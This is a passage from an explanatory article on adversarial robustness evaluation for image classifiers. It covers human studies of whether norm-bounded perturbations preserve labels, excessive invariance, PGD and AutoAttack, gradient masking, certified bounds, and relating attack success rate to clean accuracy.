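This shows that a small norm does not guarantee that an input keeps its label, but the budgets were large. The $\ell_2$ norm of 6 is twelve times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people with smaller changes. They also say their results do not imply that earlier adversarial inputs were visible, since an attack need not use its budget in the most harmful way.

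Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for models also affect people. They added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, then attacked all ten at once. Each perturbation had an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 32/255. The 38 participants saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and then chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers also showed images with the perturbation turned upside down, which degrades the image about as much, but the perturbation no longer fits the image. The adversarial perturbations influenced people's choices. However, the researchers had chosen the perturbation size so that a person with plenty of time would still see the right class, so the result concerns hurried perception and does not undermine the label.

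People with more time can also be misled if the perturbation comes from a robust model. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs to online participants for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal classes. Perturbations made for a standard network had almost no effect. When the perturbations had an $\ell_2$ budget of 30 and were made for a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target class with the same budget did not work. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

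This is probably because a robust network has learned not to rely on many of the fragile patterns that people cannot see. To make it misclassify an image, an attack has to change something that people also use, such as the shape of a head or the texture of fur.

A budget of 30 is again far above the standard one. The images had 150,528 values, so it allows a typical change per value of

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077,$$

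or about 20/255, while the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on ImageNet is 4/255. Random noise up to this size does not disturb people. A norm therefore says little about what people will see unless one also knows the direction of the change.

### Do people still see the original label at 8/255?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on CIFAR-10 images attacked within the usual norm budget. The researchers first trained a classifier that reached 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses. The classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images wrong.

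Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images at their own pace, rating their confidence in each answer as low or high, and then labelled the clean versions. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. The team therefore estimates that about 10% of the images in that set no longer fit their original label. One picture of a horse, for example, looked like something else after the attack. The 90.46% accuracy matches the ceiling of about 90% that the team had predicted for models from its scaling laws.

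The researchers also sorted the 2,629 images into valid and invalid, with GPT-4 as a fourth labeller. An image was valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of another class. The rest were mostly too unclear to label.

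The study was small, and its participants all worked on the project and knew the images had been attacked. The 10% also includes images that were already hard to read before the attack. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so they must have misread about 300 to 400 of the clean ones. That suggests the attack itself caused errors on roughly 600 images, or 6% of the test set.

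The 90% estimate of human accuracy could also be too high, because nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the classifier got right. The attack may have changed what people see in some of these images without changing the classifier's label. The estimate covers only attacks on one very robust model. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on a standard model would change what people see in far fewer images, so the problem probably grows as models become more robust.

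Even so, the study casts doubt on the assumption behind the 8/255 budget that no permitted change alters an image's label. If the estimate is roughly right, a classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image would score about 90%, and it could reach 100% only by giving answers that people consider wrong.

### Models that ignore too much

Adversarial training trains a model to keep its prediction when an input changes slightly, but some small changes alter the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that labels every image "cat". No perturbation can change its output, so every attack on a picture of a cat fails. But the output is still "cat" if someone replaces the cat with a dog.

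They call an input that exploits this weakness an invariance-based adversarial example. In an ordinary adversarial input, the label stays the same and the model's answer changes. Here the label changes and the model's answer stays the same:

$$O(x+\delta) \neq O(x) \quad\text{but}\quad f(x+\delta) = f(x).$$

A less extreme case is an MNIST classifier that first sets every pixel value above 0.5 to 1 and every other value to 0. Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or white, so this step removes most changes of up to nearly 0.5, and the classifier looks very robust. But grey strokes just below the threshold can make a 1 look like a 4 to people, even though the network receives the same input as before.

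Whether a norm-bounded test rewards such behaviour depends on the distance from an image to the nearest recognisable image of another class:

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\,\|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ clearly shows another class}\,\}.$$

If the budget $\epsilon$ is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, a model can pass the test on $x$ only by giving the same answer to two images that people label differently. If $\epsilon$ is smaller, this cannot happen, but the test may leave out larger changes that people would ignore. The distance $\epsilon^*(x)$ also varies from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to turn into each other than others, so a single budget may be too large for some images and too small for others.

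Tramèr and colleagues built MNIST images to measure the effect. For each test digit, their program found the training digit of another class that came closest to it after small rotations, shifts and resizing. It then moved the test digit towards that one as far as the norm limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

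With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the researcher on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the researcher on 88%. An $\ell_0$ version of the program succeeded on 55%, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels.

They then tested the images on a model with a certificate, a proof that it gives the correct MNIST label on at least 87% of test digits under any change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images for that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof suggested. But its labels matched those given by people who had looked at the altered digits only 63% of the time. On the images made by hand, they matched 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing.

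The proof was correct. It established that the model's answer would not change, but the right answer had changed.

Undefended networks agreed with people more often on these images than adversarially trained ones did. When the program had changed people's answers with a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training never did. The sample was small because the program had succeeded on only about a fifth of its 100 images. More convincingly, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

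Such models still classify ordinary digits well because MNIST digits are all centred and upright, so some crude features predict the label much better than they would in real handwriting. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives perturbations of 0.4 but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. These overly robust features are the counterpart of the fragile ones that Ilyas and colleagues found. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

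All of this comes from one simple dataset with very large budgets. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained models to withstand such large changes. They expect the same problem elsewhere as models become more robust, and suspect that some CIFAR-10 defences aimed at a budget of 32/255 already had it. Bartoldson and colleagues found a hint of it at 8/255, where a perturbation like those they use in training made one horse look partly like a dog. Adversarial training would still have taught the model to label that image a horse.

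### Could something better replace the norm?

Tramèr and colleagues proved that replacing the norm with a distance that perfectly matches human judgement would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Suppose that a distance always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Then anyone could correctly classify a new image, including any that current classifiers get wrong, by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

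Perceptual distances may improve on norms even though they are imperfect. Structural similarity (SSIM), for example, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and gives identical images a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues found that it can score similar images too low and different images too high. A picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against a slightly moved copy. A picture of one animal scored 0.89 against a picture of a different animal, but only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself.

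LPIPS, a more recent distance, compares the internal features that a neural network computes from two images. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, report that earlier researchers trained models against LPIPS-bounded attacks and made them more robust to $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, colour changes and slight warping, all at once. But the limit then depends on a network, which may have blind spots of its own. An LPIPS budget is also harder to interpret than a rule that no pixel value may change by more than 8/255.

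Another option is to test with several kinds of change. The attacker might choose between an $\ell_2$ perturbation, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation and a rotation, and the model would have to withstand all three. This catches models that resist only one kind. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single type that is simple to define is probably not enough.

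But combining imperfect limits does not remove their faults, as Sharif and colleagues point out. If a change has to satisfy only one of the limits, the attacker can still use every label-changing perturbation that any one of them permits. If it has to satisfy all of them, the attacker still cannot use a harmless change that any one of them forbids. Each added type of change also needs its own budget and its own attack. Rotations, for example, need a different search. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, Engstrom and colleagues' gradient attack left accuracy at 62.7%, while trying ten random rotations and shifts reduced it to 20.1%.

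A tester can also use changes that the model's designers did not train against, such as artificial fog, snow or the marks left by image compression. Dai and colleagues complain that "unforeseen" has been a loose term for such changes. For example, the changes used to train models with LPIPS already covered much of what testers later used. They propose calling an attack unforeseen only if its set of permitted changes $T$ contains all the changes used in training, $S$, as well as others.

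They then ask when robustness to $S$ should carry over to $T$. Split the model into a part $h$ that turns an image into a list of features and a part that picks a label from those features. The variation of $h$ is how far the attacker can move the features, on average:

$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,\,x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Here $T(x)$ is the set of inputs the attacker may submit in place of $x$. Under mild conditions on the loss and the final part, the expected worst-case loss under $T$ exceeds that under $S$ by at most a constant times $V(h,T)$. Designers do not know $T$, but they can penalise variation under $S$ during training and hope that variation under $T$ falls too. Adding this penalty to LPIPS training improved accuracy against LPIPS attacks by 21%.

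The hope can fail, for example when $S$ contains only the unaltered image, because the variation under $S$ is then zero for every model and gives no information about $T$. Zimmerli's team found a similar limit in practice when networks fine-tuned on geometric patterns generalised to new shapes but not to new colours. Testing on unforeseen changes helps check whether a defence is too narrow, but the score depends on which changes the tester picks, and designers can train for them once the test is public.

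The most direct replacement for a norm is to ask people. Sharif and colleagues recommend human studies alongside any distance measure, and Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing images from the benchmark when people can no longer recognise the label. Human studies are slow and expensive, and they have to be repeated for each new model because attacks on different models produce different images. The attacker could also use a separate norm limit for each image, small enough to preserve its label, but nobody has a reliable automatic way to set that limit.

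### Norms as a minimum test

Bartoldson and colleagues' results also support keeping the norm. After they removed the 727 invalid images, their classifier's robust accuracy rose only from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the corresponding estimate for people was 96.46%. Most of the classifier's errors at 8/255 were therefore real faults, made on images that people could still label.

A norm is precise, so a proof can also cover every permitted perturbation at once, which isn't possible with a limit such as "people still see a cat". Despite their criticism, Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness to norm-bounded changes a useful benchmark task.

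A norm-bounded test sets a minimum that any robust image classifier should meet, provided the budget is small enough that label changes are rare. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4 on MNIST is far too large, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 seems to be near the limit, at least for the most robust models. A classifier that passes still needs separate tests with rotations, patterns, fog and any other changes it is likely to encounter.

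## How is the worst permitted change found?

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Even if the attacker could only raise or lower each one by the full 8/255, there would be $2^{3072}$ possible perturbations, far too many to try them all. Attack programs therefore search, usually by following the gradient, and can miss the worst perturbation.

### Largest loss or smallest change

An attack can take the budget as given and look for the perturbation that raises the loss most:

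$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$r(x) = \min\{\,\|\delta\|_p \;:\; f(x+\delta) \neq y\,\}.$$

If both searches were perfect, it would not matter which one a tester used, because a budget $\epsilon$ is enough to fool the model exactly when $r(x) \le \epsilon$. In practice, a minimum-norm attack is convenient for comparing several budgets because one run gives a distance that the tester can check against all of them. The tester has to rerun a fixed-budget attack for each budget.

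A minimum-norm attack has to balance two aims, since the smallest perturbation of all is no change, which causes no error. A well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner combines them in a single quantity to minimise. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, write it as

$$\|\delta\|_p^p + c \cdot \max\big(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; 0\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the model's score for label $i$ on the altered input and $c$ sets how much an error is worth. Once a wrong label has caught up with the right one, the second term is zero and the search only has to shrink the perturbation. Another attack, DeepFool, treats the boundary between two classes as flat. It uses the distance formula for a linear classifier to jump to where the boundary should be, then repeats the calculation from there because the real boundary curves.

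### Projected gradient descent

The usual fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to train models and to test them. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every pixel value.
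2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and keep only the sign of each slope.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back onto the budget. If a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original, set it to exactly $\epsilon$ away.
5. Clip every value to the valid range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, typically 20 to 1,000 times. Then restart from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run ends in an error.

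In symbols, steps 2 to 5 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big),$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\Pi_{B(x)}$ moves a point to the nearest one in the permitted set $B(x)$. (The attack climbs the loss, but it counts as "descent" on the negative loss.) For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attack scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks a perturbation that has grown too long.

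The linear classifier with three inputs shows the arithmetic. It answers "yes" to $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.7)$ with a score of 0.15, and the attacker wants to push the score below zero with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The weights are $(2, -1, 0.5)$, so the loss rises when the first and third values fall and the second rises. Starting from zero instead of a random point, with steps of 0.02, the attack proceeds like this:

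| Step | Perturbation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0.15 |
| 1 | $(-0.02, +0.02, -0.02)$ | 0.08 |
| 2 | $(-0.04, +0.04, -0.04)$ | 0.01 |
| 3, before projection | $(-0.06, +0.06, -0.06)$ | −0.06 |
| 3, after projection | $(-0.05, +0.05, -0.05)$ | −0.025 |

The answer is now "no". Clipping has no effect because the altered values, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.65, are all valid. Further steps would end at the same point, and so would a single step of 0.05. Small steps help only when the model's gradient changes along the way, as a neural network's does.

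A search of this kind can get stuck at a point where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest possible. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, but with nearly the same loss. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, but they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

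The conjecture held up fairly well on their own models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked these models with a stronger set of methods, and robust accuracy fell from the reported 47.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.6% to 88.5% on MNIST. The reported figures for many other researchers' models were much further off.

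### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack makes a model misclassify 40 of 100 test images, the model's robust accuracy on those images is at most 60%. The tester has the altered images as proof of those 40 errors, but the search may have missed permitted changes that would cause errors on some of the other 60.

Running more attacks can tighten the bound, as long as the tester combines the results image by image. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly before any attack. One attack causes errors on images 1 to 30, and another causes errors on images 21 to 50. Accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but only 50 images are classified correctly under both. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds on it.

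In principle, robust accuracy can be computed exactly. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If we knew which units were passing a number on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, whose worst case is easy to compute. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, and the perturbation can change the pattern. With 300 units, there could be more patterns than atoms in the observable universe, and image classifiers have many thousands of units, so checking every pattern is impractical.

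Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, note that finding the worst permitted change is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, and that even approximations are hard to obtain. Exact verification programs use rough bounds to rule out many patterns at once and split up only the remaining cases, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially.

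### When the search fails although adversarial inputs exist

Gradient masking is the condition in which a model's gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial inputs that exist. It can arise from something as trivial as the scale of a model's scores. Suppose a network gives the right label a score of 5 and the only other label a score of 3, which it converts into a probability of about 88% for the right label. Multiplying both scores by 100 never changes which label wins, but the probability now differs from 1 by only about $10^{-87}$, so the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the right label. Its gradient is

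$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

When $p_y$ rounds to 1 and every other $p_i$ rounds to 0, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy. Their best gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left the model's accuracy at 79.7%, while a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the scores by a constant before running ordinary PGD was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

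*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence's design can cause masking. A defence can include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, which the attacker can replace with a smooth function. It can add randomness that makes each gradient unreliable, which the attacker can counter by averaging over many random draws. It can also process the input repeatedly, for instance by adjusting it until it resembles a typical training image. The slopes of these repeated steps multiply, and the result is either enormous or close to zero. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the processing by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

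The paper examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely, leaving accuracies of 0% to 9%, and the seventh partly, leaving 55%. (For defences that also used adversarial training, these figures are for the defence without it.) The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

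The paper also lists signs that masking may be hiding adversarial inputs:

- One large gradient step fools the model more often than many small steps.
- An attack that sees only the model's outputs does better than one that uses its gradients.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.
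- The attack still fails on some images when the size of the perturbation is unlimited, although the attacker could then replace the whole image.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate. If it does, the search was stopping too early. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one defence required a million. If a defence is random, they advise fixing the random numbers and confirming that the attack then works. They also advise against relying on the attack used in training, since the model may have learned to resist that attack in particular. Even so, they think some useless defences would probably pass every check.

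Another check is to plot the loss at each step to see whether the search is making progress. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, warns against reading too much into such plots. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average losses at the end of the attack were about 12.5% apart, but under attacks with a budget of 0.2 they kept 8.35% and 68.24% accuracy, respectively. Durgule concludes that the step at which each image first fails is more informative than the loss.

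But the loss curves came from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have similar robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so it is not surprising that their curves were similar too. The network trained with a budget of 0.1 lost nearly all of its robust accuracy when the attack budget doubled, which shows how quickly protection can disappear outside the training budget.

### AutoAttack

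Testers once had to choose a step size, a loss and a number of restarts for every model, and a poor choice made the model look robust. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings.

Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of $2\epsilon$. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best point found so far. One version, APGD-CE, uses the cross-entropy loss. The other, APGD-DLR, uses the ratio

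$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio the same, so the scale of the scores cannot hide the gradient.

FAB is a minimum-norm attack related to DeepFool. The last attack, the Square Attack, sends up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack aims both APGD-DLR and FAB at nine wrong labels in turn. Each targeted attack is harder to achieve than an untargeted one, but the tester needs only one of the nine to succeed. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of APGD-DLR reduced accuracy further than the untargeted one.

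Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, where it came within 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that four of the models classified correctly, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 8/255:

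| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Defence A | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Defence B | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Defence C | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |

Defence A would look excellent if tested only with APGD-CE, but the Square Attack succeeded far more often despite using less information about the model. This is one of the warning signs of masking. FAB had no effect on defence B. The combined accuracy figures for B and C are lower than those under any single attack because different attacks succeeded on different images.

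Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the strongest possible attack. Its settings are fixed, so it cannot replace an adaptive attack, which a tester designs for a particular defence.

### No attack is best everywhere

Sheatsley and colleagues looked for a single strongest attack. They split eight known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss, the rule for taking steps and the use of a random start, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these on seven datasets, including images, network traffic, malware and phishing pages, with $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. They also varied how much the attacker cared about computing time. For each budget, they recorded the lowest model accuracy that any attack produced, then ranked the attacks by how close they stayed to that level across all budgets.

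No attack was best at every budget, and the ranking changed with the norm, the dataset and the model. On MNIST with the $\ell_2$ norm, the ten best attacks on a standard model had a median rank of 445th on an adversarially trained one. Attacks that did well under $\ell_0$ often did badly under $\ell_\infty$. A random start, for example, usually helps, but it wastes an $\ell_0$ budget because it changes nearly every value before the search begins. Many of the new combinations beat the known attacks. To bring an MNIST model below 1% accuracy, the best new $\ell_2$ attack needed half the budget of the best known one, while the best new $\ell_\infty$ attack needed only 8% less.

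Sheatsley and colleagues found that cross-entropy nearly always worked better than the ratio loss on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. This seems to contradict Croce and Hein, since the ratio loss had been the most successful in AutoAttack. The likely reason is that Sheatsley and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein's untargeted ratio attack left 46.0% accuracy, cross-entropy left 44.8% and the targeted ratio attack left 44.3%. Changing one setting can therefore reverse the order of two losses, which is a good reason to run several different attacks.

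The ranking is relative to the best of the 576 attacks, not the true worst case, so it would not reflect any adversarial input that all of them missed.

### Certificates give a lower bound

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a certificate, the proof that no permitted perturbation changes the output. The true robust accuracy then lies between two figures that a tester can compute:

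$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

One way to get a certificate is to follow the whole permitted range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. This is interval bound propagation. Suppose each input $j$ of a layer lies within $r_j$ of a central value $c_j$. If the layer has weights $W$ and offsets $b$, its output $i$ lies within

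$$\sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j \quad\text{of}\quad \sum_j W_{ij}\, c_j + b_i.$$

For a unit that turns negative numbers into zero, the method applies that rule to both ends of the range. At the last layer, the certificate holds if the lowest possible score for the right label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label.

In the three-value classifier, the score lies within $3.5\epsilon$ of 0.15. With $\epsilon = 0.04$, it is between 0.01 and 0.29, so the answer must stay "yes". With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the range extends down to −0.025 and the proof fails. In this case, a permitted change really can flip the answer.

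In deeper networks, the interval method often fails to prove that a robust model is robust, because it does not track how values depend on each other. If two units copy the same input and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. The interval method lets each copy vary separately and gives a range from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

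Researchers therefore train networks to be easy to certify. Adversarial training lowers the loss that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while interval training lowers an upper bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine the two. Their network learns to match an adversarially trained "teacher" on attacked images while also keeping its interval bounds tight. Oddly, training with more precise bounds than intervals has usually given worse results, apparently because the more precise bounds are harder to optimise. These are the results of the combined method under $\ell_\infty$ budgets (TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet):

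| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The two bounds give the robust accuracy to within a few points, and to within one point on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The teacher for that case had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, at 41.99%, but the verification program could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, so the teacher's robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 42%.

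Comparing bounds from different methods can also reveal a weak test. Croce and Hein examined an MNIST model with a reported robust accuracy of 96.38%. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, so the original figure was too high. A proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so no future attack can lower the new figure by more than 0.64 percentage points.

The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, from a network with a specialised architecture. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. The AutoAttack figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the gap is large enough that a designer has to choose between a much better test result and a proof.

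### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for networks that are too large for interval methods. It turns a classifier $f$ into a new one, $h$, that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most frequent label:

$$h(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big),$$

where $\eta$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every value. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the most frequent label and $p_2$ that of the runner-up.

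A perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise by a distance of $\|\delta\|_2$. The noise around the new centre overlaps heavily with the noise around the old one, so the probabilities cannot change much. The greatest loss for the top label occurs if $f$ assigns that label to everything on one side of a flat boundary and $\delta$ points straight at the boundary. Even then, the label keeps a probability of at least

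$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. By the same argument, the runner-up can rise to at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_2) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. The top label stays ahead as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big),$$

which is the radius that Prach and Lampert give. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, it is about 0.32.

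The argument does not depend on what is inside $f$, so it works for any network, but the guarantee applies to $h$, not $f$. Nobody can compute $p_1$ exactly, so the tester estimates it by classifying noisy copies of the image. This makes each prediction slow and limits the radius. If all 1,000 copies receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that $p_1$ is above about 0.993, which limits the radius to 0.62 for $\sigma = 0.25$. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to about 0.95.

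*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also uses smoothing noise. It reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.75, and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. These figures are not comparable with the $\ell_\infty$ results of Melis and colleagues.

Another kind of $\ell_2$ certificate involves no sampling. If a two-class network's score can change by at most $K$ times the distance its input moves, no perturbation shorter than the score divided by $K$ can change the answer. For the three-value classifier, $K$ is the Euclidean length of the weights, and this rule gives the exact distance to the boundary, 0.065. For a deep network, multiplying the layers' separate limits gives a value of $K$, but it is usually far too high unless each layer is designed to keep distances nearly unchanged. Most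 networks of this kind have had at most 32 million weights. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained versions with one to two billion weights and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1.

One counterexample would refute an interval certificate. A smoothing certificate is slightly weaker, because at 99.9% confidence up to one in a thousand may be wrong by chance in the sampling. Carlini and colleagues add that certificates cover only the inputs someone has checked. A user can compute a certificate for a new image, but it shows only that small changes would not alter the model's answer. Without the true label, the user can't tell whether that answer was right to begin with.

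## Why must attack success be read together with clean accuracy?

A classifier that labels every image "cat" is useless, but its attack success rate is 0%. The rate covers only the inputs that a model classifies correctly before the attack, so it does not show how many such inputs there are. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask anyone who proposes a defence to report clean accuracy as well, since a defence that greatly reduces it may not be worth using.

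### From attack success to robust accuracy

Suppose a test set has $N$ inputs. The model classifies $M$ of them correctly before any attack, and the attack then causes errors on $S$ of those $M$. Clean accuracy is $M/N$, the attack success rate is $S/M$, and the model still gets $M-S$ inputs right. Since

$$\frac{M-S}{N} = \frac{M}{N}\Big(1-\frac{S}{M}\Big),$$

it follows that

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

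The table applies this to three invented models, tested on ten classes of equal size. The last column shows the "success rate" a tester would report if they wrongly counted inputs that the model misclassified before the attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy | "Success rate" with clean errors included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 38% | 62% |
| B | 80% | 45% | 44% | 56% |
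| Constant answer | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The constant model has the lowest attack success rate, model A has the highest clean accuracy and model B has the highest robust accuracy. The attack success rates alone, 60% against A and 45% against B, are not enough to determine which model gets more inputs right under attack. If B's clean accuracy were 60% instead of 80% and attacks still succeeded 45% of the time, its robust accuracy would be 33%, below A's.

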